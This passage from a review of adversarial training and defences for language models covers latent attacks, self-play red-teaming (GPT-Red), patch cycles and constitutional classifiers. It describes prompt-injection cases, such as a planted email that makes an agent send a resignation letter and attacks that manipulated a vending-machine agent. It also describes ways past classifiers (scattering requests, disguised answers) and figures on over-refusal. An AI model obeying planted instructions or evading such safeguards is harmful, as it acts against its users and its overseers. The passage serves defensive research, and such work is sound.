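The first two methods more than halved the score for translated requests, even though neither used translations in training. They barely reduced the score for coding tasks. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in the other two models they tested, from the Qwen and Mistral families. These are average scores, so they can't be compared directly with Hu and colleagues' success rates. An average of 4 could mean slightly harmful replies to many requests or fully harmful replies to a few.

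Chen and colleagues argue instead that the attacks used in training aim for too narrow a range of replies. DAT varies the prompts, but its attack on each prompt pushes the model towards a fixed harmful reply, usually one that simply complies. Real jailbreaks produce harmful content in many forms, including role-play and computer code. Their attack has no target reply. It searches for 64 different directions in which to push an early layer, then measures how each push changes a later layer, where the model's behaviour takes shape.

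If $c_k$ is the average change from the $k$th push, the search maximises the nuclear norm of the matrix $C=[c_1,\dots,c_{64}]$, a measure of size that satisfies

$$\|C\|_*\le\sum_k\|c_k\|,$$

with equality only when all the changes are at right angles to one another. Two changes of length 1 in the same direction give a norm of about 1.41, while two at right angles give 2. To get a high score, the search therefore has to find pushes that have large effects and different ones. Some of the directions it found produced role-play, some code and some replies in other languages.

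An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B supports this diagnosis. Training on the 64 most dissimilar directions from a set of 512 gave as much robustness as training on all 512, and both did better than training on a single targeted direction. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, with no attack, reached the lowest training loss but produced the least robust model. Optimisation had succeeded on its training data, which is more evidence that the problem is narrow coverage.

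The new method is also faster per direction. Its search finds 64 directions at once, so each one takes 0.012 seconds, compared with 0.85 for a targeted latent attack, although it needs more memory. However, the comparison comes from the new method's designers, who trained the competing versions themselves. They also took some of their training data and their test for over-refusal from the same benchmark, though they kept the requests separate. On Mistral, their model refused slightly more harmless requests than the DAT model.

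### What internal perturbations leave out

The main objection to all methods that perturb vectors is that resisting small internal changes need not protect a model against a rewritten request or a long conversation. By definition, a continuous attack on the input vectors of a prompt with $n$ tokens gives the model exactly $n$ vectors, so no choice of $\delta$, however large, can reproduce a rewrite that keeps the meaning but has more tokens. Attacks on inner layers perturb the states that a particular prompt produced, and another prompt may produce very different ones.

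Larger perturbations don't solve this. When Chen and colleagues strengthened their attack on Qwen2.5-7B, robustness improved up to a point and then declined slightly, while over-refusal rose. They think that very strong perturbations put the model into states outside its normal range. Training on those states makes the model less useful and may teach it little about real attacks. They acknowledge that their perturbations cover only a limited set of straight-line changes around the model's normal states, and that real jailbreaks probably follow more complicated patterns.

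The objection rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that the training fails in practice. GCG adds tokens to the prompt, so it isn't a continuous attack either, yet continuous training protects against it very well. PAIR rewrites the whole request, and its success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 30% to 13% after training on continuous attacks alone. Training against internal changes evidently teaches the model something more general than the formula requires. But nobody can yet predict where the protection will carry over. The same Llama model resisted suffixes but not diffusion prompts, and the methods that generalized to foreign languages did not generalize to code.

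DAT responds directly to the objection about rewrites, because it changes the prompt before it perturbs the vectors. But it covers only the rewrites its generator tends to produce. For example, none of Hu and colleagues' five attacks specifically tests past-tense rewriting.

Long conversations are a bigger gap. An attacker can approach a subject gradually, so that no single message looks like a harmful request and the model's earlier replies become part of the prompt. Hu and colleagues limited their training texts to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, which is too short for such an attack. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues tested attacks spread over several turns. A diffusion model could presumably fill in a whole conversation leading up to a harmful reply, just as it fills in a single prompt. But the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, so 16 examples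 per behaviour would cover a far smaller share of them.

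## Training an attacker and a defender against each other

In most adversarial training, only the defender learns. A search algorithm or a fixed generator supplies the attacks, and once the defender resists the kinds it tends to produce, further training against them teaches it little. Self-play trains an attacking model and a defending model at the same time. When the defender learns to resist an attack, the attacker stops being rewarded for it and has to find a different one. If this works, nobody needs to anticipate the next kind of attack.

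OpenAI's GPT-Red, from July 2026, is the largest attempt so far. Two smaller projects came before it. One used self-play, and the other supplied many of GPT-Red's training tasks.

### One model playing both sides

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model to play both attacker and defender. Each round starts with a plain request, harmful or harmless. As the attacker, the model rewrites the request, either disguising a harmful one or making a harmless one look dangerous. As the defender, it answers the rewritten request without seeing the notes it made while planning the attack. A separate classifier judges the result. The attacker wins if the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so a defender that refuses everything will often lose.

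The paper proves that a simplified version of this game would make the model safe if training reached a perfect balance. Suppose a scorer gives the defender's reply $d$ to prompt $a$ a score $r(a,d)$ between −1 and 1. Unsafe replies score below zero, a bare refusal scores zero, and safe, helpful replies score above zero. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The defender could always refuse everything and score zero, so its equilibrium score $v$ can't be negative. The attacker already uses the prompts that give the defender its lowest score, so every other prompt gives at least $v$. For every prompt $a$, therefore,

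$$r(a,\,d^*(a))\;\ge\;v\;\ge\;0,$$

where $d^*$ is the defender's equilibrium strategy.

This doesn't contradict Wolf and colleagues' theorem that some prompt will bring out any surviving bad behaviour. They assume that the model still has an ill-behaved component, and a defender at this equilibrium would have none. But the equilibrium proof doesn't show that training will get there, and two models that each follow their own gradient can spiral away from the equilibrium. The proof also assumes an attacker that can find the worst possible prompt, while a real attacker is a neural network that has tried a limited number of prompts. "Safe" here means safe according to the scorer, which can be wrong.

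Self-play did better than training either side alone. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while under self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The table shows the share of test cases in which attacks worked against defenders based on Qwen2.5-14B. All three tests are static.

| Test | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Trained by self-play |
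|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak (disguised harmful requests) | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| HarmBench (disguised harmful requests) | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN (well-known role-play jailbreaks) | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

Self-play has a large advantage over training on fixed attacks on WildJailbreak, but none on DAN. WildJailbreak also supplied the plain requests used in training. Liu and colleagues then tested attacks that adjust to the model. PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request, succeeded on 21.8% of test cases before self-play and 10.8% afterwards. The success rate of an attack that builds up over a conversation fell only from 76% to 66%. The self-play game lasted a single turn, so the model had never been trained against multi-turn attacks.

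Self-play avoided much of the over-refusal that other methods cause. Training Llama-3.1-8B with targeted latent attacks reduced the share of harmless XSTest requests it answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. With self-play, the model still answered about 95%. The disguised harmless requests probably explain much of this result, since they let training penalize unnecessary refusals throughout.

### Tasks that a program can check

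Both sides in self-play will exploit a judge that makes mistakes. *IH-Challenge*, by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), is a set of tasks that a short program can judge. A typical task puts a rule in the system message, such as never revealing a PIN or always including the word "kiwi", and lets the attacker write a lower-ranking message. The program then checks whether the model's reply broke the rule. The rules are easy to follow, so a failure usually means that the attacker's message overrode them.

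A model could do well on many of these tasks by refusing whenever it saw a password. To prevent this, some tasks give it a password that isn't secret and count a refusal as a failure. Removing these tasks from training raised the model's average robustness from 94.1% to 95.7% but lowered its score on over-refusal tests from 95.0% to 83.1%.

Guo and colleagues used the tasks to train GPT-5-Mini, a small commercial model, against an attacker model whose parameters stayed fixed. The attacker could test each draft attack on the current defender and revise it, so its attacks became harder to resist as the defender improved. 127 paid testers then tried to break the original and trained models, with a bounty for success. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, despite averaging 33 attempts per task against the original and 52 against the trained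 one. Their success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%.

This setup still trained only one side. The paper ends with the question of what would happen if the attacker and defender trained together, and a guess that this might need rewards a program can check. Otherwise, both sides could drift towards scoring well with the judge and away from real attacks and real resistance.

### How GPT-Red learned to attack

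Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker and defender together, on tasks that included an expanded version of IH-Challenge. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent commercial GPT-5 model. The researchers call this the largest safety training run ever documented.

Most of the tasks began as ordinary training exercises for assistants, such as browsing the web, reading email or editing code. Turning an exercise into an attack scenario only requires choosing a piece of untrusted content that the attacker may edit. Suppose a user asks an assistant for gardening advice, and the attacker controls one web page in the search results. One training iteration goes like this:

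1. Choose a task and one of several defending models to carry it out.
2. Choose where the attack will go and what it should achieve, such as making the assistant send someone a private email. Show the attacker the user's latest message and the original web page.
3. Let the attacker write drafts, try them on the defender and revise them. Discard these trial runs and keep only the final version.
4. Check that the final version follows the rules on what the attacker may change. An invalid attack earns nothing.
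5. Put the attack in the web page and let the defender continue the task from there.
6. Calculate a reward for each side.
7. Update both models by reinforcement learning.

The attacker may change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files, so it cannot change the standing instructions a user gives a coding assistant. But GPT-Red sometimes has more information than most real attackers. After trying a draft attack, it can sometimes see everything the defender did next and the probabilities the defender gave to each token.

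For indirect prompt injections, the rewards work roughly as follows.

| Outcome | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| The defender obeys the planted instruction | Reward | No reward |
| The defender ignores it and completes the user's task | No reward | Reward |
| The defender ignores it but fails to complete the task | No reward | No reward |

Because of the last row, one side's gain is no longer always the other's loss. Liu and colleagues' theorem assumes that it always is, so the theorem doesn't cover this game. For direct injections, the two sides' rewards are often exact opposites, and a program usually decides who won.

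The validity checks stop the attacker from winning in ways that would be impossible outside training. Without them, GPT-Red might learn to rewrite parts of the assistant's search tool, which the owner of a gardening website couldn't do. Programs and language models check each attack's position, format and sometimes length. In jailbreak tasks, they also reject attacks that don't look like a plausible conversation with a user. If the attacker replaces an image, the new one must still contain the facts the defender needs to answer the user's question.

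Some dubious wins still counted. In one task, the system message banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The checking program treated the Chinese characters as symbols and gave the attacker the win. In another, the attacker tried to make the model lose count of its brackets by asking for a data structure with 50 nested levels. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous rules like the one about symbols. Training on such cases may make a defender better at following awkward instructions, but this has little to do with security.

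### One defender or many

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. This is expected, given how the attacker is rewarded. Suppose trick A works on model 1 in 90% of attempts and on model 2 in 10%, and trick B does the reverse. An attacker trained only against model 1 earns the most reward by always using A, and nothing rewards it for learning B.

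If the attacker meets both models equally often, using A every time succeeds in only 50% of attempts. An attacker that identifies the model before picking the matching trick succeeds in 90%. Training against several defenders therefore rewards the attacker for learning a wider range of attacks and for probing a target before choosing one.

In a run with nine frozen defenders, Wallace and colleagues took the attacks that had worked on each model and tried them on the other eight. Many failed, because the attacker had learned attacks suited to particular models instead of one that worked on all of them. Both the number and the variety of defenders mattered, and the most useful defenders differed in which kinds of attack they resisted.

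This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that self-play kept attacks varied even when one model played both attacker and defender. But their run was much smaller, and the attacks in GPT-Red's single-defender runs may have had more time to become repetitive. Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with an attacker facing one fixed defender, which is an easier baseline to beat than an attacker facing nine defenders.

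Self-play could also have produced the cycle in which a defender learns to resist attack B and forgets how to resist attack A. To check for this on the IH-Challenge tasks, Wallace and colleagues saved copies of both models throughout a run and tested attackers from each stage against defenders from each stage. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders, both early and late, so the attacker was not simply losing old skills as it gained new ones. The defender's resistance to held-out attacks also rose fairly steadily. During training, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist it.

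### Frozen and trained attackers

Self-play is worthwhile only if it produces a better defender, because using a frozen attacker is simpler and takes less compute. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three attackers: a frozen language model that wrote attacks without feedback, a frozen model that could query the defender and revise its attacks, and an attacker trained by self-play. The defender that faced the trained attacker improved fastest and became the most resistant to direct prompt injections.

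The test probably favoured that defender, because a defender that has practised against trained attackers should do well on attacks written by similar ones. Of the six sources of direct-injection tests, four consist entirely of attacks by trained attackers, and a fifth mixes these with attacks from other methods. Only TensorTrust, drawn from an online game in which people attacked each other's defences, is independent of OpenAI's attackers. Hu and colleagues' test with diffusion prompts had the same problem.

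Liu and colleagues avoided this weakness by testing on older benchmarks, which contain no attacks by the attacker they trained. Their results also favour self-play, but by less on some tests and not at all on DAN. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that training against an attacker that learns produces a better defender, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

An attacker can also learn something general when the defender doesn't learn. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) at the chip company NVIDIA trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to attack fixed targets. It got better at pursuing goals left out of its training. But in OpenAI's attacker-only runs, the attackers did well mainly against the model they had trained with and less well against others. These results are compatible because an attacker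 can learn to handle new goals while still relying on a particular target's weaknesses.

### GPT-Red against people

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers using a public competition from 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, in which 464 participants tried to hide instructions in emails, web pages, code files and other material that an AI agent would read. The competition covered 41 scenarios and 13 models. An attack succeeded only if it made the agent do something harmful and left no sign of it in the agent's final message to the user.

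Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. The rules gave them some advantages over real attackers because they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. But each attack had to work in a single turn, with no chance to respond to what the agent did.

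OpenAI rebuilt part of the competition and replaced the human attacks with new ones that GPT-Red wrote against GPT-5.1. According to the blog post announcing Wallace and colleagues' work, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals.

Some of that difference comes from being able to query the target repeatedly. When GPT-5.5 had to write one attack per scenario without testing it, it did about as well as the competition's participants. With query access it did much better, and GPT-Red did better still. The participants could also make repeated attempts, but they divided their time among 13 models and chose how hard to try. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find new kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

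GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent that the company Andon Labs had built. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This matters because the attacks carried over from the simulation to a live system that GPT-Red had only partial information about.

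### GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of the attacks by how often each had worked on a defending model. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out all of agentic coding, in which the model edits files and runs programs, and one dataset from each other broad area, such as web search.

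The results depend heavily on the test and on what OpenAI counted.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks | What OpenAI counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger half, held-out datasets and agentic coding | Collected beforehand | Successful defences | Above 50%, and up to 89% |
| Rebuilt competition | Written for GPT-5.6 by GPT-Red | Attempts that worked | Below 4% |
| Direct prompt injections | Written for GPT-5.6 by GPT-Red | Attempts that worked | 0.05% |
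| Text imitating the model's own reasoning | Collected beforehand | Successful defences | 95.9% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | Collected beforehand | Successful defences | 100% |

Earlier models were much more vulnerable. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of attacks that imitate a model's private reasoning. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that more than 90% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on GPT-5, released in August 2025, and fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6.

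GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1 and its result of under 4% against GPT-5.6 both come from the rebuilt competition, but they aren't directly comparable because the first is a share of scenarios and the second a share of attempts. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts the second figure at about 3.8% and points out that the chance of success adds up over many attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

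The old attacks in the first row of the table seem to do better than new ones written specially for GPT-5.6. This is probably a selection effect. OpenAI chose many of the old attacks because they had already worked on something, whereas the rates for new attacks average over everything GPT-Red tried, including its failures. The first row is arguably more worrying for a developer, because close to half the attacks may still have worked in the worst of those tests.

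Testing on the stronger half of the attacks does test generalisation, because GPT-5.6 had to resist attacks more effective than any it had seen from that set. But the same attacker wrote both halves, so they probably share many patterns. Agentic coding is further from the training data because the tasks are different too. Still, these results mostly show that resistance to GPT-Red's attacks in one setting carries over to its attacks in another.

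The replayed human attacks come from a different source, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, according to grades in which a human reviewer had corrected one mistake. But participants wrote these attacks in 2025 to defeat older models, and no one revised them after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded. The test is therefore static, and defences have often passed static tests before failing against an adaptive attacker.

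OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives a weaker result on another static test. Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, resisted 91.0% of a set of strengthened prompt injections in search and function calling, compared with 42.3% for GPT-5.1 and 69.7% for GPT-5.4. The 9% that still succeeded matter because OpenAI already knew about these attacks.

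### What happens if the attacker trains again

GPT-Red had finished training before OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, so GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders that learned alongside the attacker.

During the tests, GPT-Red could try drafts on GPT-5.6 and revise them, so it adapted within each attempt. Its parameters stayed the same, however, and what it learned from one attempt did not make it better at the next. Wallace and colleagues do not report training GPT-Red, or any other attacker, further against the finished GPT-5.6. Doing so would come closer to a full inner search.

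OpenAI researchers had run that experiment on a smaller model a few months earlier. After training GPT-5-Mini to resist a frozen attacker, Guo and colleagues fixed its parameters and reversed the reward. They then trained an attacker, a version of GPT-5 that they had trained not to refuse, and rewarded it when the defender broke the rules in the IH-Challenge tasks. The attacker's success rate started low because the defender was strong, then rose gradually during training. When a second model monitored the defender's replies for broken rules, the attacker improved much more slowly.

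The same hardened model had scored 100% on OpenAI's internal static test of prompt injections, up from 44% before training. That test used different tasks from the ones the new attacker trained on, so the two results are compatible. Together they show that a perfect score on a static test is weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker that keeps learning.

GPT-5.6 might do better than GPT-5-Mini under the same treatment, because it is a stronger model and trained on much more varied attacks. But Wallace and colleagues expect further training to produce new attacks. They hope for a "flywheel", in which each more robust model gives the next attacker more to learn from, and that attacker then helps to train a still more robust model. This requires the next attacker to find attacks that succeed against GPT-5.6. Those attacks would help OpenAI's training programme, but they would also show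 that GPT-5.6 had weaknesses that GPT-Red missed.

How much this matters depends on whether outsiders can build such an attacker. One of GPT-Red's creators, Chris Choquette-Choo, told MIT Technology Review that copying it would not be easy, and few attackers have OpenAI's computing power. But Padmakumar and colleagues trained a useful attacker using only a small open model, although they tested it on small targets. People can also find the same weaknesses without a trained attacker. A team unconnected with OpenAI came up with a very similar version of the imitation-reasoning attack for a hackathon at around the same time as GPT-Red, though OpenAI claims that GPT-Red found it first.

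Another reason for caution is that OpenAI built the attacker, trained the defender and ran the tests in the table. Jessica Ji, a security analyst at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that the results looked very promising, but she did not replicate them. However, in the rebuilt competition, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 without the additional safeguards that surround the model in its products, so real attackers would probably succeed less often.

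It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. OpenAI compares GPT-5.6 with earlier models, which differ from it in many other ways, instead of with a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The comparison is further complicated because OpenAI had already used earlier automated attackers in training, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper by Wallace and colleagues, or GPT-5.3 according to the blog post about the work.

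The difference affects how to interpret OpenAI's figures for known prompt injections in connectors, which link an assistant to services such as email. GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of these injections and GPT-5.2 resisted 97.1%. If the paper is right, early versions of the method may have contributed to the improvement. If the blog post is right, something else caused it, and most of the improvement on this test came before automated attackers were involved.

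### Conversations, images and jailbreaks

GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks that use images or take several turns. Wallace and colleagues name all three as areas for further work. The training did include some multi-turn tasks, and GPT-Red learned to produce convincing images, such as a receipt containing a false web address. But MIT Technology Review describes it as weak at back-and-forth conversations, which human attackers handle easily, and not yet very good with images.

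GPT-5.6's results on jailbreaks follow the same pattern. OpenAI tested Sol with attackers that could probe, adapt and escalate over a conversation, using strategies taken from its own red-teaming. Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5 and other recent models, despite the progress on prompt injections. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on updated versions released in August, reports the same result for Sol and for the smaller model Luna. OpenAI treats these results as provisional because it is still changing the test. The attacks targeted the models without their usual additional safeguards.

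If training against GPT-Red had taught GPT-5.6 a general ability to recognise manipulation, we might expect some improvement on jailbreaks too. But the model can resist a prompt injection by checking where an instruction came from, because a web page has no authority to tell an assistant what to do. In a jailbreak, the instruction comes from the user, whom the model should normally obey, so it has to judge the request itself. Checking the source wouldn't help much with a harmful request that a user introduces gradually.

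There is some evidence of transfer in the other direction, from rules about authority to harmful requests. Guo and colleagues gave their hardened GPT-5-Mini a written safety policy in the system message, which turned harmful requests into conflicts between system and user instructions. Unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model stayed as helpful on those tests. The tests used difficult conversations modelled on real use, not adaptive jailbreaks.

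OpenAI also claims that GPT-5.6 became more robust without refusing more legitimate requests. The blog post by Wallace and colleagues describes thorough tests of over-refusal and general ability and reports no loss, but gives no figures for over-refusal. Guo and colleagues did publish figures for GPT-5-Mini, which show that a model can avoid over-refusal and still become slightly less pleasant to use. Its score on the TensorTrust over-refusal test only fell from 91% to 90%, and its results on science and mathematics questions held up. But its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, in ordinary conversations fell from 71% to 66%, and its score for matching users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

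## The case for treating retraining as routine maintenance

Software companies rarely expect to release a program with no security flaws. They fix flaws as they find them and limit what an intruder can do in the meantime. Some AI developers now take a similar approach to attacks on language models. They accept that every model will fail against some attack, so they focus mainly on fixing each weakness quickly and limiting the damage an attacker can do before then.

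OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and says it is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that making any model immune to jailbreaks is probably impossible. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, according to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*.

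Suppose attackers discover $\lambda$ new working attacks per day on average, each attack keeps working for $T$ days, and each open hole causes damage $h$ per day. The expected damage per day is then

$$\lambda\,T\,h.$$

Adversarial training is mainly meant to lower the discovery rate $\lambda$ by making attacks harder to find. A developer who can't get $\lambda$ to zero can still reduce the damage by closing holes faster (a smaller $T$) or by giving the model less power to do harm (a smaller $h$). If discoveries come at random, at least one hole is open for a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda T}$ of the time. With one discovery every 30 days, that fraction is 45% if each fix takes 18 days and about 10% if each takes three. But $T$ is measured from when an attacker finds the hole, which may be long before the developer learns of it.

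### One patch cycle

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an AI agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI launched it in October 2025. In December the company described a security update, prompted by a new class of prompt injection that its own automated attacker had found. A full patch cycle has six steps:

1. **Discovery.** OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent, as it later did on a larger scale with GPT-Red. The attacker found ways to steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps. Some of its strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.
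2. **Reproduction.** A simulator runs the agent against the attack and returns a full record of its reasoning and actions. In OpenAI's example, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The record can help to show where the agent started treating the email as an instruction.
3. **Variants.** The attacker revises its attack and runs the simulation again. With only one version to train on, the agent might just learn to distrust resignation letters.
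4. **Training.** OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks, giving priority to those that currently succeed.
5. **Regression tests.** The developer reruns old attacks, in case the model has forgotten how to resist them, and ordinary tasks, in case it now refuses to write out-of-office replies. OpenAI's account doesn't describe this step.
6. **Release.** By 22 December, OpenAI had sent the newly trained agent to all Atlas users.

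OpenAI also used the attack records to improve its monitoring and other safeguards around the model. According to TechInformed, the updated defences flagged the resignation attack, which shows that the patch worked on one known example. OpenAI didn't publish success rates from before and after the update or say how long the cycle took.

OpenAI hopes to find vulnerabilities before outsiders do. Its own attacker has an advantage because it can read the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI hides from users. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, told users that the company was investing in "rapid response loops to stay ahead of our adversaries" (Fortune, 2025).

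OpenAI has not always stayed ahead of new attacks. In January 2026 the security company Zenity told OpenAI about further weaknesses in Atlas. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes Zenity's demonstration that August, in which Atlas sent a message to every contact in a user's WhatsApp account. OpenAI replied that it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year, but that doesn't establish whether or when it fixed this weakness. Zenity found Atlas the best protected of the browser agents it tested.

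### From one example to a thousand

When outsiders find a weakness first, the developer may have only one or two examples to learn from. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a developer can do with so few. They protected three models, including GPT-4o, with an input classifier, a separate language model that reads each prompt and decides whether to let it through. They then gave the defender one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies, such as encoding a request or approaching it gradually over a conversation.

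A larger language model read the example, summarised its strategy and wrote a new prompt that applied the strategy to a different harmful request. Peng and colleagues call this jailbreak proliferation. They made 1,000 attempts per strategy and fine-tuned the classifier on the results and ordinary users' queries. They then adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate roughly the same.

The share of test attacks that worked fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks using the same six strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 for more distant variants, which used a different code or an extra disguise. Averaged over close and distant variants, attacks worked about 12% of the time when the classifier trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, and about 1.3% of the time with 1,000 attempts to generate variants per strategy. Using a more capable model to write the variants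 helped less than generating more of them. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules from the same examples. These rules worked well on close variants but much less well on distant ones.

The models and attacks in this experiment are now out of date, and even the distant variants were modifications of strategies the classifier had seen. The refusal figures probably look better than they should, because the ordinary queries in training came from the same collection as those in the test. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, if not in time to stop the reply. They warn that an attacker who knew how the defence worked might design attacks to evade it.

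### Why a classifier is easier to update

Peng and colleagues used a classifier with 8 billion parameters and didn't change the models it protected. The computation needed to train a language model on a given amount of text is roughly proportional to its number of parameters. Updating the classifier would therefore take about a fiftieth of the computation needed to train a hypothetical 400-billion-parameter chatbot on the same text.

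The saving in testing may be larger. Retraining a chatbot can change anything it does, so the developer has to check the whole model again before release. GPT-5-Mini, for example, became slightly worse at ordinary conversation after OpenAI trained it to resist attacks. A classifier makes one decision, so the developer only has to check which attacks it misses and which harmless requests it blocks. If an update goes wrong, the developer can restore the old classifier without changing the chatbot.

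However, the classifier has to run on every request, so a defence that is cheap to update can be expensive to operate.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system designed for such updates. Anthropic writes a "constitution" that sets out which kinds of content to allow and block, and generates training examples from it. When a new threat appears, the company can change the constitution and generate new examples. One classifier reads the user's prompt and another reads the reply as the model writes it. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Anthropic found the attack success rate over 10,000 test prompts fell from 86% to 4.4%. But the system added 23% to the computation needed to run the model, and it refused 0.38% of real traffic.

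*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes what amounts to a patch cycle for the classifiers themselves. Further testing had exposed two classes of attack. One scattered the parts of a harmful request through a longer, otherwise harmless text. The other made the model disguise its answer to look harmless to a classifier that checked the answer without the prompt. The fix was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the prompt and answer together.

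Attacks that evade classifiers also make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. But they expect that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

They then made the system cheaper in stages and invited people to attack each version. The table counts high-risk jailbreaks, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

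| System | Added computation (rebuilt 2025 design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The last two versions save computation by screening everything cheaply and sending only suspicious exchanges to an expensive classifier. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $p$, then the average cost is

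$$c_1+p\,c_2.$$

In the third version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges, so the average compute per exchange was about 0.43 times what the second classifier uses. The final version replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers the chatbot has already computed while writing its reply. The probe adds almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, which lowers the average to 0.055, about one-eighth of the third version's. For those exchanges, the system combines the probe's score with the classifier's before deciding. Because the probe uses one particular model's internal numbers, a developer would probably have to fit it again after retraining that model.

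People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version, and none found a universal jailbreak, one that gets the system to answer all eight questions in similar detail. They found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours of work. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but weaker evidence that it is harder to break than earlier versions. At the rate seen with the rebuilt 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average. If they arose independently, there would still be one or none about 12% of the time.

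Cunningham and colleagues measured the refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, by running the system on real traffic for a month. Some of the refused queries may have been dangerous, so the rate of mistaken refusals is at most 0.05%. Mistaken refusals are easier to keep rare with a classifier for weapons questions than with one for a subject that many people ask about every day.

### An urgent patch for Fable 5

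Cybersecurity is one of those everyday subjects, and Anthropic had to patch a classifier for it quickly in June 2026. It had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new classifier with the government's help. The controls ended on 30 June, and the model returned the next day.

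The cycle therefore took at most 18 days from the directive. Such turnaround times are rarely public, though this one includes negotiations with the government as well as engineering. Anthropic said that the new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure how well it blocks variants. The classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. When it blocks a request, even by mistake, the user gets a reply from an older model, Opus 4.8.

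Anthropic says this jailbreak posed little risk because several weaker models could do everything it had made Fable 5 do. The company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which creates a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier should then reach only material inside the margin, which gives the developer time to fix the flaw.

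### Limiting what an attack can do

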